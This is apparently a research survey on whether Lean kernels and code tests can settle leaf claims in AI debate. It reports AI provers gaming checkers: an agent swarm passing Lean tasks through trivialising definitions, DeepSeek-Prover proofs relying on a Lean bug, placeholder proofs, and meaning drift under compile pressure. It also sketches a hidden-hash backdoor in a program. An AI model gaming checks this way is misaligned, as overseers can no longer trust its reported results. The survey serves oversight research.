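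The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Each Lean definition and theorem it accepts therefore corresponds to something true about sets, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement unless set theory is inconsistent. The theorem covers mistakes in the checker's code and flaws in Lean's logic, but not faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron reduces that risk, because a fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's compiler too.

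The argument is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. On this account, a false theorem would get through only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted that proof and con-leche had a mistake that the theorem happened to exploit. That is much less likely than a bug in a single kernel.

The size of proof libraries may become a bigger problem than logic. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

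### Will AI systems exploit the bugs themselves?

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but an earlier case comes close. In Rute's discussion, Niels Voss lists an incident from April 2025, when a Lean user noticed that some proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid and relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. The bug was outside the kernel, and listing the axioms behind each proof would have exposed it. The model may have found the bug by chance during training, but a judge who accepted the proofs would still have been misled.

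Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether somebody will publish, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have discussed it, and the flaw must have taken at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may come from a bug in Lean or from a subtly wrong formal statement.

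Both bettors expect more bugs and more cheating. The one betting on a flawed proof argues that AI companies train models on formal proofs, which rewards whatever gets past the checker. (Training debaters to win before a machine judge would create the same incentive.) The other thinks Lean experts would notice sooner, because an attack on the kernel has to remain in the exported file. Experts can safely examine that file with many tools, and a trick that fools one tool tends to look strange in another. But the second bettor admits to having thought little about misleading statements and definitions, which every kernel would accept.

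### Gaps that AI reviewers missed

Formalization is also useful for less famous theorems. In *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, Enomoto (2026) studies collections of an algebra's modules, which are the structures the algebra acts on. Some collections are closed under taking quotients and others under taking submodules. Claude Fable 5 conjectured that for certain algebras there are equally many of both kinds at every size. AI systems contributed essential parts of most of the proofs, while Enomoto chose the direction of the research and questioned the arguments.

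Several AI reviews of the manuscript found nothing wrong with the arguments for collections of sizes three and four. On 31 July 2026 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the paper in Lean, and by the next day the formalization had revealed gaps in both arguments. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them and after eight days had formalized almost the whole paper.

On 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript revealed a different problem. Two branches of the main theorem in Lean depended on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own. The Lean theorem was valid, so the kernel was right to accept it, but the extra assumptions made it weaker than the theorem in the paper. Further work removed them by the next day.

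For debate, the first discovery is a warning against treating agreement between AI systems as evidence. Those reviewers could all have served as judges, and they would have passed a proof with a gap. The kernel settled whether the proof had a gap, but it could not check whether the paper makes the same assumptions as the Lean version. A debater with both texts could have pointed to a single assumption in the Lean version and asked where the paper makes it.

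### A human audit of ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalized the main results in Lean. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remained, but the assessments vary in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one. Sienicki and Sienicki also contributed to the assessments and state that they are not independent of them.

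One reviewer seemed to have found a mistake in a chapter on quantum information. The formula gave the probability of failure, which the manuscript marks with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and it was withdrawn in the revised audit. A human judge could make the same mistake if given a debate as extracted text. A kernel checks the formal proof itself, so a bar lost in extraction could not affect its result.

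The chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture is the least settled. One of its two assessments recommends major revision because several steps in the written proof are too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki class the verification as incomplete, but their doubt concerns the written argument. OpenAI's Lean code contains a complete proof of a formal version of the theorem. If that version matches the published theorem, the theorem is true even if the written proof has a gap.

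Conversely, a successful Lean proof does not make the written one correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system told to produce Lean code that compiles can change the meaning of an argument to make the code compile. They show that this affected OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In a debate about whether a theorem is true, the mismatch would not matter as long as the formal statement matched the theorem. It would matter if the leaf claim was that a particular step of the written proof is valid, because the kernel might have checked a different step.

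### Statements that nobody has prepared

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for the first criterion. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library still lacks several of the definitions. The company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

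The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof would not reveal a definition that let extra groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

A Lean file may also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone told only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily think the conjecture was settled.

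In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow distinguishes well-known conjectures from the ordinary lemmas found in a preprint. Even an honest and helpful author can't easily show a typical referee that the Lean version of an ordinary lemma has the same meaning as the original. Most leaf claims in a debate would be like these lemmas. A debater would write the formal statement for the occasion, with no vetted version in Mathlib to compare it with and no crowd of volunteers to check it.

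These proofs also became known because they succeeded, while failed formalizations usually go unannounced. They built on years of earlier work by Mathlib's contributors. These cases are therefore no basis for estimating how many disputed claims a kernel could settle, even within mathematics.

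## Measurements of whether formal statements say what was meant

Most leaf claims would need a new formal statement, and several research groups have measured how often AI systems write one that accurately expresses the intended claim. A statement that compiles may still express the wrong claim, because compiling shows only that the code follows Lean's grammar and combines objects of compatible types.

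### One exercise, three statements

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave an AI agent a textbook exercise about matrix groups. A nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices is closed under products and inverses, and the reader must prove that *G* contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version amounts to this:

```lean
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ)
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
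    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (products : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (inverses : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The first two lines introduce *n* and *G*, the next three are assumptions, and the last is the conclusion. The 1 is the identity matrix, and "sorry" is a placeholder for a proof.

Lean compiles this, but the statement is false whenever *n* is at least 1. Some matrices, such as the zero matrix, have no inverse. Lean still needs a value there, so its library sets the inverse of such a matrix to zero. A set that contains only the zero matrix then meets all three assumptions without containing the identity. The textbook excludes this case, because every matrix in a matrix group has an inverse. One more assumption repairs the statement:

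```lean
    (invertible : ∀ A ∈ G, IsUnit A)
```

"IsUnit A" means that *A* has a genuine inverse. Now suppose that whoever makes the repair forgets the "∈ G":

```lean
    (invertible : ∀ A : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ, IsUnit A)
```

This assumes that every *n* × *n* matrix has an inverse, but for *n* of at least 1 the zero matrix has none. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept proofs both that *G* contains the identity and that it does not. In a debate, this is worse than the agent's original mistake, because nobody can prove the agent's version, while this one has a valid but worthless proof.

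The same agent got a quantifier wrong in an exercise about loops. The original requires a function to turn every loop in a region into one that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version requires only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. This condition is always true, because a loop that never leaves its starting point is shrinkable.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports similar faults in five collections of test problems for AI provers. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is 0, so a formula copied symbol by symbol can change meaning. One problem assumed that a certain period was the smallest possible, but its definition of "period" made this impossible.

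Some differences between a formal statement and the original are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing assumption is an exercise about linear maps, whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. They call this assumption essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace has a complement there too. The Lean version is true and more general, so a proof of it would settle the exercise. A debater who pointed out the missing assumption would not have given a reason to reject that proof.

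### Compile rates and faithfulness rates

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no official Lean translations to compare with, and one statement can have several faithful versions. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

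| System | Compiled | Accepted | Real errors among translations that compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with Lean and search | 87.2% | 57.7% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 78% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 79% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 96% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 97% |
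| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 100% |

All systems except the agent had one attempt and no tools. People judged the agent's failures for the last column. For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5 examined each failure with the help of Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed its findings. When Zhang and colleagues tried this procedure on 57 translations that people had judged unfaithful, it found 47 of them. (Gemini's 33% is one error among three failures.)

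The agent's wide gap between compiling and accepted translations comes mostly from Lean's error messages. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 these messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted from 45 to 127. But a model that keeps editing a translation until the errors stop can change its meaning, and the number that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76.

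Newer models do far better. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% from each. The review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected, but Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so their true error rates remain unknown.

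### When the graders disagree

To test the AI judges, three people scored 59 translations by another system, Aristotle, without seeing the judges' grades. The judges' combined verdict matched the human majority on 54. Acceptances were more reliable than rejections. The human majority confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances of Aristotle's translations, but considered 13 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful.

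The reviewers often disagreed with one another too. Pairs of them agreed on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations. They scored the agent's version of the matrix exercise 10, 5 and 2. Lean later showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements.

An AI judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are correct.

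Lean can expose some of these false alarms. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one new model's translation and rejected a nearly identical one from the other new model. Claude wrote proofs that the two versions were equivalent, and a fixed checking program confirmed nine of them. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 had scored one copy 10 and the other 2. Lean also refuted four of GPT-5.2's stated reasons, including a mistaken claim about which permutation a product gives.

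Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. The checker therefore required an equivalence proof to derive each statement using the other. Zhang and colleagues still regard equivalence as support for faithfulness, not proof of it.

### Shortcuts hidden in definitions

Unlike these translators, an AI system that earns a reward for every accepted proof has a reason to cheat. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports a case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which one swarm of AI research agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

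In the shop's sorting program, Alice could take such a shortcut by defining "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted. The kernel will then accept a one-line proof that her program's output is sorted. A list of the axioms behind the proof will look normal, because she has added none. Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention a cruder trick that the list would expose, which is to use a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. In another study, an audit threw out 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder.

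The Comparator tool would catch Alice's trick only if somebody else had already fixed the definition of "sorted".

An author can also make this kind of mistake by accident. In a formalization of kinetic theory, which describes large numbers of moving particles, one statement was trivially true because the class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the statement, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

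### Checking a step as well as its conclusion

Sometimes debaters agree on a theorem but disagree about one step of a written proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using Lean on such a step. The formal statement must be faithful, and it must be local, meaning that it covers the same small inference as the written step.

Suppose Alice writes that 16/64 = 1/4 because the two 6s cancel. Lean can prove the equation by ordinary arithmetic, but Alice's reasoning is still wrong, because the same rule would turn 13/32 into 1/2. A formal statement tests her reasoning only if it includes the rule about cancelling digits. Longer arguments have the same problem. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a Lean proof that *a* implies *c* leaves both steps unchecked, and a strong prover may find a route that avoids *b*.

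FaithSieve uses a language model to split a proof into small inferences and pick out suspicious ones. It translates these into Lean and counts Lean's result only if the translation scores well for faithfulness. The score is √(*P* × *C*) × *H*, where *P* measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, *C* how well it preserves the conclusion, and *H* its overall fidelity. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because *P* is an average, it can hide a fatal omission. If a translation keeps nine of ten assumptions and preserves the conclusion perfectly, *P* is 0.9 and √(*P* × *C*) is about 0.95, though one missing assumption made the matrix theorem false. *H* and separate thresholds for critical parts are meant to catch such omissions, but an AI model assigns all the scores.

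Wang and colleagues tested whether FaithSieve could find the first wrong step in a proof, or report that there was none. On 350 olympiad-style problems, it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The gains come from the whole method, including the splitting, not from Lean alone.

If Lean fails to prove a step, the step may still be right. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, therefore requires anyone who objects to a step to prove that it is false under the theorem's hypotheses, or that it fails in at least one case where they hold. The paper shows that nobody can prove either claim about a step in a proof that the paper's checker has accepted, unless the axioms or hypotheses contradict each other.

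Splitting also helps without a proof assistant. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has an AI agent write out each step in more detail and justify every outside theorem it uses. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all 10 invalid ones, while a model judging each proof as a whole caught 8. But the agent failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these relied on a certain group being linear, which experts in the field take for granted but the agent would not assume. Anyone translating the proof into a formal language would also have to decide whether to write that assumption down.

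Larger collections of proofs are harder to grade. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with ten problems in number theory. Its 228 submissions contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code, some in Lean and some for computer algebra software. The paper's pipeline runs the code, has AI models summarize the proof and the code separately, and lists conflicts between the summaries. For code, it raised three AI graders' agreement with the human experts from 54.2% of verdicts to 63.3%. Always giving the most common verdict would also have achieved 54.2%. For written proofs, the pipeline reduced wrongly favourable verdicts from 7.1% to 4.9%, but overall agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3% because the graders also marked down more good proofs.

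### How an opponent can attack a formal statement

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for places where a formal statement doesn't say what was meant, and can often turn such an objection into something a machine can check.

If Alice's statement is false, Bob can prove its negation. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tells its AI prover to negate the entire statement, including the assumptions. For the agent's matrix theorem, Bob would use the set containing only the zero matrix to prove that some set meets the assumptions but lacks the identity. If Bob could keep the assumptions and negate only the conclusion, he could use contradictory assumptions to "disprove" a statement that Alice could also prove.

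When the assumptions are contradictory, Bob can prove this by deriving a falsehood from them. For the version without "∈ G", he sets *n* = 1 and applies the assumption to the zero matrix.

A statement may be true and its assumptions consistent even when one of its definitions is bad. Bob can then derive an absurd consequence of the definition, such as that the list 3, 1, 2 is "sorted" by Alice's definition. The judge still has to recognize the absurdity, but that takes much less expertise than reading the definition.

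Bob can also write his own translation and try to prove it equivalent to Alice's. If he succeeds, the difference in wording does not matter. If he can prove only that Alice's version implies his, her theorem still establishes his version of the claim. Failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the translations differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic search for equivalence proofs on 183 pairs of accepted translations. It found proofs for 113 pairs and did not settle whether the other 70 were equivalent.

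A specific objection helps the judge even where no machine check is available. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, compared a fairly weak model's judgments of whole solutions with its judgments of single proposed errors in them. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. The second figure assumes that somebody has already proposed an error, which is the opponent's job in a debate.

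A successful attack does not show who made the mistake. One of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements is false as printed because its author put a condition on the wrong space. A literal translation is also false, and Bob could disprove it. The judge would then have to decide whether the debate was about what the book printed or what its author meant.

### Errors found by proof and disproof

The largest record of such mistakes comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have had to correct 291 unfaithful statements. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and most of their successes reveal that a statement was wrong. The paper does not report how many corrections began this way.

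An audit of 100 of its statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones, even though about half of the 100 were textbook results or simple tests of definitions. Four were unprovable as written, so a disproof might have exposed them. Three were weaker than intended, and a suspiciously easy proof might have exposed one or two of those. The other seven differed slightly from the original but were still valid problems and at least as hard as the intended ones, so a prover could work on one for years without finding the error.

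Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 10,318 problems, counting copies and revised versions separately, and got 4,833 warnings. Only 398 of these came with machine-checkable evidence of a fault. Half of those were in one collection, where problem files introduced axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 were concrete counterexamples. To see how much such faults affect test scores, they corrected 20 unprovable problems and tested two AI provers that had solved none of the originals. One solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2.

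Some of these mistakes are simple once found. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated problem about four different primes that add up to 190. The translation required each prime to be a single digit, which leaves only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and these add up to 17. The original probably meant two-digit primes made from those digits. The prover proved the negation. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) repaired one problem that a missing pair of parentheses had made unprovable. It also removed three assumptions from a 1990 competition problem. These assumptions had given AI provers help that the human contestants did not have.

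Objections without such evidence are much less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems for six kinds of mismatch. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A debate could require the opponent to back each objection with a proof, which would remove most of the false objections but also exclude some sound ones, such as Bob's complaint that the shop wanted ties left in order of arrival.

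### What people still have to read

After these attacks, somebody still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect this to be much less work than checking the proof, and suggest rechecking a random sample of the comparisons to learn how often people and AI agents get them wrong.

The original claim may also be unclear. *Formal Conjectures* separates translation errors from cases where the source leaves something out or does not state what its author intended. In Problem 978, Erdős asked whether a certain kind of polynomial takes infinitely many values with no large repeated factors. Repeated attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed several more conditions, and the wording of the original problem changed as a result.

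Even when a formal statement is clearly wrong, people may describe the fault differently. When Aristotle proved Erdős's Problem 124, *Formal Conjectures* reported that the Lean statement had contained an unintended extra assumption, which the proof did not need. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the proof trivial and the formulation weaker than Erdős intended. Both accounts can be true, since a statement may be too weak in more than one way, but deciding what Erdős intended requires reading what he wrote.

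Famous theorems also make the saving look larger than it may be in a debate. The corrected matrix theorem takes seven lines to state but can be proved in one sentence, by multiplying any matrix in *G* by its inverse. Leaf claims are small, so many will probably have short proofs too. For those, checking that the statement is faithful could take a person longer than reading the proof.

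## Experiments with code and tests as the judge

Debaters may not need a formal statement when the debate is about a program, because they can run it. One failing run refutes the claim that the program is correct, but passing runs prove the claim only if they cover every possible input. Even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

Random tests can show that failures are rare. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 passes 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. But a program that fails on one input in a billion almost always passes all 3,000, and anyone who wanted to hide a fault would make it rare.

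### A debate with a program and an input

A simple debate gives each side one move:

1. Alice submits a program and claims that it does the task.
2. Bob reads the program and submits one input, along with the output he considers right.
3. A machine runs the program on that input.
4. Bob wins if the program's output is wrong. Otherwise Alice wins.

Bob does better than random testing because he can study the code first. A fault that affects one input in a billion may be obvious to someone who reads the line that causes it. The rules need a time limit, because without one a program that never stops could never be shown to fail. Both sides must also run the program in the same environment, as in a dispute game.

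Alice can still plant a fault that Bob can see but can't trigger. Suppose the shop's checkout program refunds an order in full if the hash of the customer's delivery note equals a certain value. Alice knows a note with that hash, but the program contains only the hash, and Bob can't work backwards from it to the note. He therefore loses under these rules, even though the line is plainly suspicious. This is the obfuscated arguments problem again. Bob could show the line to a person, or demand a proof that the program never gives such a refund, which Alice could not supply.

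### Who decides what the right output is

Step 4 assumes that somebody knows the right output. This is easy for a sorted list, but suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders over £50. Bob submits an order of £55 with a £10 voucher, and Alice's program charges for delivery. Running the program can't show whether that charge is correct, because the answer depends on whether the shop meant £50 before or after the voucher.

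The debaters could get the right output from several sources:

| Source of the right output | What a machine can settle | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outputs for a list of inputs | Whether the program gives those outputs | Every expected output on the list |
| A reference program | Whether the two programs agree on an input | Which inputs count, and whether a difference is a fault |
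| A general property | Whether an input violates the property | Whether the property is right, and what it leaves out |
| A full specification, with a proof | Whether the program meets it on every input | Whether the specification describes what they want |

The shop's old checkout program could serve as a reference, but its answer for the £55 order may only reflect that its programmer never thought about vouchers. Checking that adding an item to an order never turns free delivery into paid delivery would catch some mistakes, but this property holds whether the £50 minimum is applied before or after the voucher. Whoever writes a full specification has to choose one, and so makes that decision for the shop.

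Researchers have tried several of these sources on automatic program repair, in which software generates patches (changes to code) to fix bugs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 contributions to this research. One study compared 638 generated patches with the developers' own fixes by running both on generated inputs. It found differences in 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, and in 16 of the 257 they had labelled right. Ten of those 16 labels turned out to be mistaken, and the other six differences were false alarms. Some false alarms arose from inputs the program was never meant to handle, and others from quirks of the developers' version.

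Another study in the audit checked that programs did not crash or misuse memory, which can be tested without knowing the expected output. This check rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. It would miss an error such as charging the wrong price, and it can also reject valid patches. One valid patch failed because it triggered an older, unrelated fault.

### Experiments in which the judge reads the code

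Most experiments on debates about code leave out step 3. The judge is a language model that reads the program and the arguments, and the researchers run tests only to check whether the judge was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. One of its nine tasks offered the judge two Python programs for a school mathematics problem. The researchers had run the programs and picked one that gave the right number and one that didn't. On this kind of task, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate beat consultancy but gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Running the two programs would have given the judge two different numbers, but the judge would still have had to work out which one solved the problem.

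In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) trained the models instead of only prompting them. For each programming exercise, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. They kept a bug only if it made the program fail at least one test, and the typical bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a program was correct.

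Every form of interaction that Hammond and Adam-Day tried improved on a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from a single prover that exchanged several messages with the verifier, and from two provers that the verifier could question separately. Debate gained less, partly because the training made an already reluctant verifier accept even fewer programs. A change to the training reduced this problem, and debate then did particularly well on a stricter measure, the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. In each case, however, a test had already exposed the bug before the conversation began. Hammond and Adam-Day were interested in tasks that are impractical to specify formally, and used code as a convenient example.

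In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. Their debaters chose their own positions, so both could propose wrong programs. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In one coding condition, GPT-5-mini debated and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged. The judge endorsed 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% with no arguments to read. When both programs were wrong, it reached the right verdict only 11% of the time after a debate, apparently because it assumed that one of two confident debaters must be right. Running both programs on an input that makes them fail would show that both are wrong.

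*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a follow-up by the same researchers and Naman Goyal, had one model write a program and a critic agree or disagree with it. The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and three pairs of models. Debate raised the score by 7 to 14 percentage points in one pair, depending on the judge's instructions, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong programs. A single message from the critic helped as much as a full debate.

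How often the judges did their own checking helps explain the difference. In the successful pair, nearly all of the judge's correct verdicts included some checking of its own. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, this share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critic's objections sometimes included an input on which it claimed the program would fail. If a machine ran the program on every such input, these claims would be tested whether or not the judge checked them.

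Other projects have also prevented the judge from running code. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) state that nobody has access to code execution, search or a calculator. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots in which people who could not program judged debates about which of two outputs a function would give. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. Running the function would have settled each debate. Such restrictions make sense when code stands in for subjects that no machine can check, but as a result the experiments provide little evidence about debates that end in a test.

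DebateCoder comes closer to the program-and-input debate. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), two models take turns writing code and tests meant to break each other's code, and continue until the code passes. The survey calls the resulting code correct, but if both models misread the task in the same way, the tests will contain the same mistake as the code.

### Wrong programs that pass and right programs that fail

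The largest body of evidence on tests as judges comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the report and the code and must write a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the developers' original fix and passed afterwards, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers screened for unfair tests.

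*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that wrong patches can pass because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Of 877 patches that had passed, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. The researchers also generated inputs on which 260 patches behaved differently from the original fix. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. A judge who knows that two programs differ, but not which behaviour the users wanted, will often be unable to decide either.

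*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests through a contest much like a debate. AI systems wrote wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. In 53 of the 500 tasks, some new tests at first required a detail of the original fix that a different correct patch might not share, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. Whether the newly rejected patches are wrong depends on whether the expected outputs in the new tests are correct.

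Audits by OpenAI found many tests that reject correct programs. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check for three. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 or so flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it.

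OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An initial filter flagged 286 tasks, of which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken and a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which the agents considered the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

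A debate could expose some of these faults before they affect a verdict. Elasky and Nakasako found that debaters who argued over each other's programs often uncovered problems in the task. This led them to audit 1,140 coding tasks, of which 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions. Repairing the tasks raised their judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, which means that much of the apparent judging error came from faults in the tasks or their tests.

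Bob, the opponent in the debate, also has an easier job than someone writing a general test suite, because he has to find a fault in only one program and can read it first. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark for the harder job, with 619 tasks and a pool of 82,579 candidate patches. The best system wrote tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it on 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled right and rejected every one labelled wrong on only 9% of the tasks.

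### Tests compared with the people who maintain the code

A patch can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, first studied this in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, none was ready to merge into the project.

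In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which had been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the AI systems against that 68%, so a system with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the systems scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

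Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. For a leaf claim such as "this patch fixes the reported fault", the tests were wrong only about the first group. The gap would therefore be smaller in a debate about what a program does than in one about whether to accept it. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions or a chance to respond to feedback would remove many of the problems.

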